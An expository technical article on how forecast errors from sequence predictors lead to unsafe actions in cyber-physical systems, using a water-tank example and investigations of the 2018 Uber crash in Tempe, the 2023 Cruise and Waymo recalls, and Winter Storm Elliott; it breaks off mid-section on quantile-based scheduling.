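# When forecasts drive safety decisions: the reliability of sequence predictors in cyber-physical systems

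## What a predictor does in a monitored or controlled physical system

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers sense and act on, such as a power grid, a chemical plant, a robot arm or a self-driving car. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes timing in its definition. These systems perform time-sensitive functions, so the right command is of little use if it arrives late.

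Many monitored or controlled physical systems act on forecasts from a sequence predictor, a model that takes a history of measurements and predicts future values, with or without probabilities. Engineers want forecasts because equipment responds slowly. A grid operator schedules generators a day ahead, a car needs distance to stop, and a large valve takes minutes to close. The decision therefore has to be based on the state the process will be in when the action takes effect, which nobody can measure yet. If the forecast is wrong, the action can come late or not at all, and people can be harmed.

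Some industries have long used predictors. ISO New England, which operates the region's power grid, has forecast demand with neural networks for more than 20 years. Vehicles and robots now carry much larger learned models, and some of those models send their output to the motors with no person in between.

### From sensor to actuator and back

A sensor measures the physical process, and a predictor turns recent measurements into a forecast. A decision rule compares the forecast with a limit or a goal and selects an action. An actuator, such as a valve, a brake or a motor, carries out the action. The process responds, and the sensor measures the response, which closes the loop.

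Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, writes the loop without a predictor as three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true state of the process at step $k$ (a water level, say), $u_k$ is the command, $y_k$ is the measurement, $w_k$ is the process disturbance and $v_k$ is the measurement disturbance. The controller does not have access to $x_k$, so its rule $\pi$ uses an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and a target $r_k$. A system that acts on forecasts replaces $\hat{x}_k$ with an estimate of the state several steps ahead and leaves the rest of the loop unchanged.

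The next state depends on the command $u_k$, so a forecast that leads to an action changes the quantity it predicted. This feedback, which weather forecasts do not have, causes considerable trouble in testing. NIST treats timing as a central concern of the architecture, including the latency between a measurement and the data's arrival in the system. Any such delay uses up part of the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead the predictor looks.

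### A tank that must not overflow

A water tank with an inlet valve is about the smallest system that has every link of the chain.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Level at which the tank overflows | 100 cm |
| Interval between forecasts | 1 minute |
| Forecast horizon | 10 minutes |
| Condition attached to the forecast | the inlet stays open |
| Standard deviation of the forecast error | 4 cm |
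| Decision rule | close the inlet when the forecast passes the trip level |
| Time the inlet takes to close | 4 minutes |

The standard deviation describes the typical size of the forecast errors, so a forecast that is 4 cm too high or too low is not unusual. The engineer still has to choose the trip level. If it is close to 100 cm, water can go over the rim when the forecast is slightly too low, but if it is far below 100 cm, the inlet will close on days when nothing was wrong.

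### Load, traffic, dynamics and robot motion

Grid operators forecast load, the power that customers draw, because generation has to match it at all times. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) describes a load forecaster built with the operator of a grid that serves an estimated 42 million people in the central United States. The model uses the last 15 days of hourly load, the temperature forecast, seasonal patterns and holidays to predict the next 33 hours of load. To fit the operator's routine, a forecast computed at 2 p.m. covers the nine hours left in that day and the 24 hours of the next, but only the next day counts towards the score. On recorded data from 2021, the model's average error for the load of whole utilities was 4.2 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for a simple seasonal rule that repeats past load.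 ISO New England has had an error goal of 1.8 per cent for most of the year and 2.6 per cent in summer. That goal is not directly comparable with the model's error, because the load of a whole region is smoother than that of one utility.

A road-user trajectory predictor takes the recent positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, together with a map, and outputs where each may go next. It usually gives several possible paths per road user, each with a probability, because a car at a junction may turn or go straight. The autonomous vehicle's planner uses these paths to keep clear of other traffic. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the two large public datasets that set the usual task. The predictor must forecast 8 seconds from 1.1 seconds of history on Waymo Open, and 6 seconds from 5 seconds of history on Argoverse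 2. Both datasets use ten samples a second, so each forecast path on Waymo Open has 80 positions.

A learned dynamics model takes the present state and a planned command and predicts the state that will follow. Engineers can use one to check a sequence of commands before a robot executes it. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) does this with recordings of a pushing task, in which the model forecasts the position of a round pusher over 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds.

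A robot policy is also a predictor, although it forecasts the robot's own next moves rather than events around it. Many current policies output a short sequence of target positions at once, called an action chunk. Zhang and Deng (2026) explain why in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey of robot learning. One pass through a large vision-language-action model, a network that maps camera images and a written instruction to motor targets, takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, but the servos in the joints need a new target every 20 milliseconds or faster. The network therefore outputs a chunk that covers half a second to two seconds, and the robot carries it out while the network computes the next one.

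New camera images cannot alter the motion while the robot executes a chunk. If someone bumps the arm, only the servo loop responds, and it holds the commanded position whether or not that is sensible. Shorter chunks would help, but *FutureRTC* (2026) notes that they often make the motion jerky where one chunk meets the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which the software freezes the actions that the robot is certain to execute during the computation and generates the rest of the new chunk to fit them. The robot then moves smoothly even with delays above 300 milliseconds. However, that delay is more than 30 per cent of the model's prediction horizon, and the frozen actions are still based on an old observation.

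### How a history becomes a forecast

Suppose the predictor has the last $L$ measurements and must forecast $H$ steps ahead. One method is to train a model $g$ that forecasts a single step, and then to feed each predicted value back in as if a sensor had measured it:

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = g(y_{k-L+1}, \dots, y_k), \qquad \hat{y}_{k+2} = g(y_{k-L+2}, \dots, y_k, \hat{y}_{k+1}), \quad \dots$$

This is a rollout. For the tank, a one-minute model would run ten times to reach the ten-minute forecast. From the second run onwards its input contains its own earlier output, and so errors can build on errors. The alternative is to train a model $G$ that outputs the whole future in one pass:

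$$(\hat{y}_{k+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{k+H}) = G(y_{k-L+1}, \dots, y_k)$$

A direct model does not feed its predictions back into its input, but it has to learn a harder function and may be less flexible. The direct model in Or's experiment accepts exactly 32 commands and cannot forecast from a shorter sequence. For traffic, Yao uses a variant that represents trajectories as polynomials. A polynomial of moderate degree gives a smooth path, without the jitter that can appear in a list of separate points.

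In Or's experiment, the rollout of a one-step model had a mean error of 0.0100 in standardised units over 32 steps, compared with 0.0226 for the direct model, even though direct prediction avoids the feedback of errors. A predictor that also took in four recent positions reached 0.0022. These results come from one run on one task, and the three networks differed in size and training, so they do not show that rollouts are better in general, only that the choice of method needs to be tested and that what goes into the history can matter more than whether the model predicts directly or step by step.

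The term "closed loop" has two meanings in this literature, which can mislead readers. *A Neural Temporal Model for Human Motion Prediction* (2018) calls a rollout "closed-loop prediction" because the model's output becomes its next input. Control engineers call a loop closed only when the output acts on the physical process and a sensor feeds the result back. A rollout can run entirely inside a computer, without a physical process.

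### Three routes from forecast to safety decision

A forecast may go to a person as advice. Triebe and colleagues describe how an operator in a grid control room assesses the situation and adjusts the forecast for the model's known biases and for outside influences that the model leaves out, sometimes under stress and with little time. They argue that operators can do this with confidence only if the model is simple enough to understand, shows how much each input contributed, and gives a range along with the single value. ISO New England has a written procedure for its hourly forecast of the current day and the next six, which combines neural networks with a search for similar past days. According to ISO Newswire's *Prior-day forecast tracking now visible on ISO Express load graph*, the ISO's forecasters check the result against events through the day and recalculate if necessary, so that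 enough generation runs to cover demand and the required reserve. A competent person therefore has a chance to catch a bad forecast, provided that something about it looks wrong.

A forecast may instead set off an alarm or a trip. An alarm calls a person, while a trip acts by itself, as the tank's inlet valve does. In both cases, the decision rule compares the forecast with a threshold to get a yes or a no. An error of 4 cm can therefore change what the valve does only when the forecast is near the trip level. In the monitor that Or built for robot commands, a trigger means only that a score has passed its reference value. It neither authorises nor blocks the action, and the absence of a trigger does not certify that the action is safe. Someone still has to specify what should happen in each case.

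The third route is through a controller, which uses the forecast at every step. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement for automated driving with two planners. At each time step, the planner computes the path that best balances progress against comfort and safety, given the predicted positions of other road users. The first planner uses only the most probable path of each road user. The second keeps a separate plan for different possible futures but makes all of these plans identical for the first few steps, so that the car can postpone choosing between them. The same forecast can therefore be harmless with the second planner but dangerous with the first, which does not account for a cyclist taking a less probable path.

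A controller acts on the forecast at every step rather than at a single moment, so small errors each shift the path slightly. Other drivers also respond to what the automated car does, so its plan affects the behavior it is trying to predict. Yao points out that treating prediction and planning as a strict one-way sequence tends to produce overly conservative driving.

### Fault, error and failure

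Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect in a signal or component, an error is the wrong value it causes, and a failure is the breach of a safety requirement that may follow. If dirt on the tank's level sensor makes it read low, the dirty sensor is the fault, the low reading and the low forecast are errors, and an overflow is the failure. Bulusu describes a drone whose gyroscope vibrates when exposed to sound at the right pitch. The biased reading distorts the estimate of the drone's attitude, and the controller then destabilises the aircraft.

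Work on this vocabulary began in 1980, when specialists in fault-tolerant computing formed a joint committee on terminology. A 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, refines the definitions and stresses that many errors never lead to a failure. For example, a reading that is too low does no harm while the tank is half empty. The paper defines failure more broadly than the definition above, as any departure from correct service, so a needless closure of the inlet also counts. Keeping needless closures separate from overflows helps in safety work, because a plant can tolerate some needless closures but no overflows. The paper also allows for failures in which every part meets its specification but the specification was inadequate.

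A forecast error is the difference between the forecast and what then happens, and it can occur even when nothing is faulty. In the tank example, the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 cm when the predictor is working properly and its sensors are clean. Repairs will not remove that error, so the design has to allow for it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

In open-loop evaluation, engineers score forecasts against recorded data, and the forecasts have no effect on what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, they let the system act on its forecasts and score how the whole system behaves. The public competitions in traffic prediction are open-loop. Bouzidi and colleagues note that these competitions require one forecast per road user and scene, whereas a car on the road has to forecast continuously. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) similarly argues that a single score against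 a recorded future cannot capture the errors that compound when a vehicle acts on one forecast, ends up somewhere slightly different and has to forecast again from there.

Open-loop and closed-loop evaluations can disagree. When Bouzidi and colleagues connected several leading predictors to planners in a simulator, higher open-loop accuracy did not always lead to better driving. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, shows one reason. In its closed-loop test of two driving systems, one drove more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Replaying recorded data could not have revealed this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car travels.

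Closed-loop tests also have limits, and some are more fully closed than others. In the simulations by Bouzidi and colleagues, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the automated car does. This makes the predictors easier to compare, but it leaves out how other drivers would respond to the car.

For the tank, an open-loop test would take recordings from periods when the inlet stayed open and compare each forecast with the level ten minutes later. A closed-loop test would connect the predictor to the valve, in a simulation or on the real tank, and count overflows and needless closures. Each forecast gives the level the tank would reach with the inlet open. Once the predictor is connected, a trip shuts the inlet, so nobody can check the forecast that caused it against an outcome. Ordinary operation therefore yields plenty of evidence about forecasts far below the trip level but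 very little about the ones that close the valve.

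## Finding the routes from a forecast error to an unsafe action

Ordinary operation gives little evidence about the forecasts that matter most, so engineers have to search for dangerous errors before a system goes into service. They do this with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm. For a forecast, the analyst works backwards from the harm to the action, or missing action, that would cause it, then to the forecast that would make the decision rule produce that action, and then to what could lead the predictor to output such a forecast. The analyst also identifies what else is supposed to prevent the harm.

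For the tank, the harm is an overflow, and the unsafe action is to leave the inlet open too long. This happens under the rule when the forecast stays below the trip level $T$ although the water is going to reach 100 cm, so the forecast has to be too low by more than $100 - T$. One such forecast is not enough to cause an overflow, because the system makes a new forecast every minute. The inlet takes four minutes to close, so the command can go out at any time from ten minutes to four minutes before the water would reach the rim, and all seven forecasts in that window have to be too low. Independent random errors would rarely do that, but a dirty level sensor or a wrong assumption about the inflow would push all seven the same way, so the analyst should look above all for persistent causes of error.

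Official documents describe the four accidents below in enough detail to trace the route from the forecast to the harm. These accidents don't show how common such routes are, because an error that another safeguard catches seldom leads to an investigation.

### Tempe, March 2018: a pedestrian without a history

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting. The software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph.

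The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's own data. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first assigned each detected object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, or to "other" if it could not identify the object. It then predicted several possible paths from the object's past positions and a goal associated with its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to drive along that lane.

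| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
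| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Two design rules explain most of this table. The first was that whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It could not estimate speed or direction from the one position it had left, so it often predicted that the woman would stay where she was. The second was that objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. When a class lasted long enough for history to build up, the goal made the forecast wrong, because the software expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along the lane and the woman was walking across it.

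A correct classification might not have been enough either. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software assigned such pedestrians no goal. It could still predict their path from their measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

The driving software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its parts worked as specified, but the specification was inadequate. Each forecast looked fairly reasonable on its own, since an object in the next lane may well be stationary. The error was obvious only from the sequence of positions, which the software kept discarding.

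The forecasts went to the car's motion planner. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every forecast put the woman outside the car's path, so the planner did not act to avoid her. The car slowed slightly, but only because of a right turn ahead on its route. At 1.5 seconds, the planner generated a path around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later steering around her was no longer possible.

Once the forecast was finally right, another rule delayed the response. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take more than a set amount of braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it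 sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

A rough calculation suggests that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little without also changing the limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up. With 1.2 seconds to go, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. While braking builds up at a constant jerk $j$, the speed falls by $\tfrac{1}{2} j t^2$ in $t$ seconds. Braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph if the car had braked at once.

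The system had lost much more time before the delay began. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. The company reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 45 mph a car covers about 80 metres in four seconds, and steady braking of about 2.5 m/s², roughly a third of the old limit, would stop it within that distance. However, the simulation was Uber's own, and it does not isolate the effect of keeping past positions because the new version contained other changes.

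The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could also have helped, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radar used the same frequency and could have misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not prioritise between two braking commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash, so the conflict was avoidable.

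The other safeguard was the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for an extended period and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

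The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The board traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing. The faulty forecast appears in the board's findings rather than by name on either list. There, the board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from known limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

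The operator's alert depended on the same forecast as the brakes. This matters for a hazard analysis because, while the forecast was wrong, neither could help, and the only remaining protection was the operator noticing the danger unprompted. The Volvo's own braking system would have provided a separate check.

An analyst could have found the problem in the design of Uber's system by asking what happens to an object's history when its class changes. Uber's accident record would not have revealed it. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and the test car hit something in only two of them.

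### San Francisco and Phoenix, 2023: vehicles in two parts

In 2023, driverless cars operated by Cruise and Waymo collided with vehicles made up of two connected parts. Each company described its case in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. These reports are the companies' own accounts and contain much less detail than the NTSB's investigation.

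On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives the order of events. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and at first the car's sensors detected both sections. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car therefore began to brake too late.

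The rear section was directly in front of the car and was slowing down, so the evidence against the forecast was available, but the software gave more weight to what it had inferred about the part it could no longer observe. Keeping past observations for longer would not solve both Uber's and Cruise's problems, because Uber's software had discarded useful history while Cruise's had relied on outdated history. A predictor also needs a limit on how long it relies on an old observation, and a check against whatever the sensors still measure. The tank's predictor could have the same weakness if it assumed that an outlet pump was still running after the pump's signal had stopped. The level sensor would then show the level rising faster than forecast.

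Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and the company updated all the vehicles by 25 March, two days after the collision. It reported no other collisions from the same cause and did not identify any other safeguard that should have prevented this one. The car was in driverless mode, so there was no driver to brake.

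In Waymo's case, two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in the central turn lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

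A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but the pickup's wheels were turned, so it stayed at an angle and off to one side. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the company's software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of vehicles in this arrangement. The report does not describe the predicted path or explain why the cars failed to react in time to the pickup's actual position. An analyst would want that explanation because reacting to the actual position is the obvious remaining safeguard when the prediction is wrong.

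The repeat collision shows how differently a fleet behaves from a group of human drivers. Let $A$ be the event that the first car misjudges the pickup and $B$ the event that the next one does. The probability that both do is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Cars that run the same software and meet the same truck do not make independent errors. If they did, $P(B \mid A)$ would equal $P(B)$, and two collisions in a row would be very unlikely. Instead, once the first car has failed, the chance that the next one also fails may be close to one, so adding more cars of the same kind provides no protection against this sort of error.

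A large fleet also meets rare situations more often than a single car does. Waymo called this arrangement exceptionally rare. Even if one car would meet it only once in 10,000 days of driving, a fleet of 444 cars, the number in the recall, would meet it about every 23 days. An analyst should estimate how often the whole fleet will face a situation and ask how quickly a problem one car encounters can lead to a restriction or an update for the others. Waymo began installing its update nine days after the collisions and finished a month after them.

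### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022: low forecasts and failed generators

Winter Storm Elliott covered most of the eastern United States on 23 and 24 December 2022. Several grid operators ran short of power and had to cut off some customers, which the industry calls load shedding. The cuts totaled more than 5,400 MW, though they did not all happen at the same time. This was the largest controlled load shedding on record in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves roughly the eastern half of the country.

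The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national energy regulator, investigated together with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the grid. Their staff found that most grid operators had forecast too little demand. FERC's *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023), a presentation of the main findings, gives the combined errors in the forecasts of peak load:

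| Day of the peak | When operators made the forecast | Combined shortfall | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | Two days ahead | 23,047 MW | 8.8% |
| 23 December | One day ahead | 17,773 MW | 6.8% |
| 24 December | Two days ahead | 13,316 MW | 5.1% |
| 24 December | One day ahead | 10,033 MW | 3.9% |

Many operators aim for a day-ahead error of no more than 2 to 3 per cent. One operator's day-ahead forecast for 23 December was 11.6 per cent too low.

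The full report, FERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), gives higher average errors of about 11.3 per cent for 23 December and 8.5 per cent for 24 December. These figures average the absolute percentage errors of eight operators and include forecasts made three and four days ahead, which were generally less accurate. The errors were mostly in the same direction, with only eight of the 64 forecasts too high. If the errors had been more evenly split, they would have partly cancelled out across the region, and operators with power to spare could have helped the others.

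The National Weather Service had warned of the cold on 14 December, more than a week ahead, but operators had difficulty estimating how much electricity people would use. Most of their models relied on three years of past load, which included few or no holiday weekends with extreme cold. One operator recorded temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows. Operators expected the holiday to reduce demand, as it usually does, but the cold outweighed that effect.

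In extreme cold, homes with heat pumps switch to electric resistance heating, and at −23 °C their hourly demand can reach four times the level at 0 °C. A model trained on mild winters will not predict such a steep rise. Errors in the weather forecasts also contributed, but when some operators reran their load forecasts with the actual temperatures, the results were still wrong.

The weakness that Elliott exposed, a lack of similar days in the data, can affect any predictor that relies on past load. Elliott is not evidence against neural networks in particular, because some of the forecasts were not machine-learned. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) assessed the coming winter with regression models, which fit a simple relation between temperature and load. Some operators also adjusted their forecasts by hand during the storm.

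If the forecast is too low, operators may schedule too few generators, and some plants cannot start at short notice. FERC found that many gas-fired generators had not arranged their fuel in advance and could not buy any by the time operators called on them. A low forecast could make this worse by delaying the call, although FERC did not measure how often that happened. A forecast that was too high by the same amount would mainly have cost money.

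Generator failures were nevertheless the larger cause of the shortage. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly out of service, about five times the combined day-ahead forecast error for 23 December and nine times the error for 24 December. These ratios are approximate because the outage figure covers a wider area. Including generators that were already out before the storm, more than 127,000 MW was unavailable. A good forecast could do little against such losses. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, was one of two operators that added an allowance for forecast error, and those two had the lowest average errors for 24 December. It still had to cut off 86 MW of demand that morning after losing more than 800 MW of generation.

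At TVA, generators began to fail shortly before 1 a.m. on 23 December, and by 8 a.m. nearly 6,000 MW was out. TVA's plan for an extreme winter had allowed for 2,800 MW of unplanned outages, and even then it was 1,284 MW short of expected demand. TVA intended to close that gap by getting customers to use less. It first cut off customers on 23 December. At 5:51 the next morning it ordered another cut of about 1,500 MW, and 21 minutes later, after losing some of its imported power, it doubled the cut. It ended the order at 11:30 a.m.

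Imports normally protect an operator when its plants fail, but during Elliott the neighbouring operators were short of power too. In the early hours of 24 December, six operators were at the highest energy emergency level at once. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region and parts of the Midwest, cut its exports to serve its customers. It also overestimated the effect of its measures to reduce demand, first putting the savings at 7,400 MW and later finding that they were about 3,500 MW.

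A simple equation shows why these problems have to be analysed together. An operator's spare capacity is

$$M = C - O + I - L$$

where $C$ is the generating capacity it has scheduled, $O$ is the part that fails unexpectedly, $I$ is net imports and $L$ is demand. If errors in $O$, $I$ and $L$ were independent, they would often partly cancel out. In Elliott, the cold increased $L$ and $O$ at the same time, and because it reached the neighbouring operators too, it reduced $I$. An analyst who checked each quantity separately could have found every risk acceptable and still missed the danger.

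The inquiry's staff reached a similar conclusion. Short-term planning typically uses a single expected value for each quantity and can cope with the loss of one or two generators. For extreme cold, FERC recommended that operators consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, covering demand, generators, fuel, transmission and the condition of neighbouring grids.

### Questions for a new system

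The four cases contain five routes from a forecast to harm. In the last, the response may come too late even if the forecast is correct. In the tank case, there are ten minutes of warning and the inlet takes four minutes to close, which leaves at most six minutes for any checks or confirmations.

| Route | Where it occurred | Question the analyst should ask | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
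| Lost history | Tempe | Which events make the predictor discard past measurements, and what does it output until it has new ones? | A restart deletes the recent levels, and the forecast stays flat while the water rises |
| Wrong assumption about an unseen part | San Francisco | Which quantities does the predictor infer, for how long, and which measurement could contradict them? | The predictor assumes that the outlet pump is running after its signal has stopped |
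| Unfamiliar configuration | Phoenix, Winter Storm Elliott | Which situations are missing from the data or the design, and how many units would misjudge them in the same way? | Someone fills the tank through a hose as well as the inlet |
| Error coinciding with another failure | Winter Storm Elliott, Tempe | What could make the forecast wrong and disable a safeguard at the same time? | A storm increases the inflow and cuts the power to the valve |
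| Delay after the forecast | Tempe | How long does it take, at worst, to get from a correct forecast to a completed action? | An operator has to confirm each closure and takes seven minutes to respond |

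## Choosing an error measure that reflects the decision

In the tank, only a forecast that is too low can lead to an overflow, and only when the water is going to reach the rim. The usual measures of forecast error do not single out such cases. For a quantity such as a level or a load, engineers often use the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the actual values $y_i$ and the forecasts $\hat{y}_i$:

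$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

For road users, they use the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted position $\hat{p}$ and the actual position $p$ over the $H$ steps of a forecast:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert p_{k+h} - \hat{p}_{k+h}\rVert$$

Both measures can rank a dangerous predictor above a safe one, even though they are sensible summaries of general accuracy and easy to calculate from recorded data.

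One reason is that neither depends on the direction of an error. A forecast 5 cm below the true level adds 25 to the sum of squares, as does one 5 cm above it. A predicted path that puts a pedestrian one metre too far from the car's lane gets the same ADE as one that puts her one metre too close.

Errors in timing can distort the ranking too. Suppose the load on a grid is 100 MW all day except for one hour at 160 MW. A forecast that places the peak an hour late is wrong by 60 MW in two hours, while a flat forecast of 100 MW is wrong by 60 MW in only one. This double penalty, as forecasters call it, gives the late forecast twice the mean squared error of the flat one, even though only the late forecast warns the operator of a peak.

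Forecasts far from the trip level don't affect the decision, but the averages also give them the same weight as forecasts near it. If the tank is half empty most of the time, the average error mainly reflects those harmless cases.

Traffic benchmarks often let a predictor output six paths and score only the one closest to the path actually taken. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that such scores reflect the predicted probabilities only indirectly. A predictor can therefore score well even if it rates the correct path as the least likely of the six, and a planner that uses only the most probable path would then act on a wrong one.

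### The cost-loss rule

A measure that reflects the decision has to start from what each outcome costs. Let $C$ be the cost of acting, $L$ the loss that acting averts, and $p$ the probability of harm if nobody acts. Acting costs $C$ whatever happens, and not acting costs $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Weather forecasters have used this rule since the 1950s. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, uses it to judge forecasts for users with different costs, because some should act on a small chance of a storm and others only when one is nearly certain.

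Suppose that closing the tank's inlet costs 10, in any unit, and that an overflow costs 1,000. The threshold is then 1 per cent. If the forecast is $\hat{y}$ and the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4 cm, the probability of an overflow is

$$P(\text{overflow}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{100 - \hat{y}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This probability equals 1 per cent when the forecast is 2.33 standard deviations below the rim. The safety margin is therefore 9.3 cm and the trip level is 90.7 cm.

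The same rule works for predictors that output quantiles. A quantile is a value that the true value stays below with a stated probability. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that acting when the probability of harm exceeds $C/L$ is equivalent to acting when the quantile at level $1 - C/L$ passes the limit. For the tank, that means closing the inlet when the 99 per cent quantile reaches 100 cm.

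The trip level is only as reliable as the error distribution used to set it. The table shows what happens at a forecast of 90.7 cm if the errors differ from what the engineer assumed.

| Actual forecast errors | Root mean squared error | Overflow risk at a forecast of 90.7 cm | Trip level that would restore 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 4 cm, no bias (as assumed) | 4 cm | 1% | 90.7 cm |
| Spread of 6 cm, no bias | 6 cm | About 6% | 86.0 cm |
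| Spread of 4 cm, 3 cm too low on average | 5 cm | About 5.8% | 87.7 cm |
| Spread of 4 cm, 3 cm too high on average | 5 cm | About 0.1% | 93.7 cm |

The predictors in the last two rows have the same mean squared error, but one has more than 50 times the risk of the other. At a risk of 6 per cent, leaving the inlet open costs 60 on average, six times the cost of closing it.

This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about using $C/L$ directly as an operating threshold. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes that the rule is optimal when the forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time. The study instead tried a range of thresholds and compared the cost of each with the cheaper of the two policies that need no forecast, always acting and never acting.

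Suppose the tank would overflow in one ten-minute period out of 1,000 if the inlet stayed open. Never closing the inlet then costs 1 per period on average. Using a predictor that catches every overflow but also closes the inlet needlessly in one period out of ten costs 1.01, so on these figures the plant would be slightly better off without it. If the owner finds this result absurd, they have set the cost of an overflow too low.

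Where people can be hurt, it may be better to decide first what probability of harm is tolerable. If that is one in a million per decision, the margin under the Gaussian assumption grows to 19 cm, but nobody can confirm from ordinary records that such rare errors follow a Gaussian curve. A later section therefore derives margins without that assumption. The rule also treats each forecast as the only chance to act. The tank's controller can wait for newer forecasts, so closing as soon as the risk reaches 1 per cent is somewhat cautious.

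### Load forecasts that are too low

A grid operator has to choose an amount of generation rather than a yes or a no. Let $C_{\text{under}}$ be the cost of each megawatt-hour by which the schedule falls short and $C_{\text{over}}$ the cost of each one too many. Scheduling one more unit saves $C_{\text{under}}$ if demand turns out higher and wastes $C_{\text{over}}$ if it does not. The best schedule is where those two expected amounts are equal, which is the quantile

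$$q^* = \frac{C_{\text{under}}}{C_{\text{under}} + C_{\text{over}}}$$

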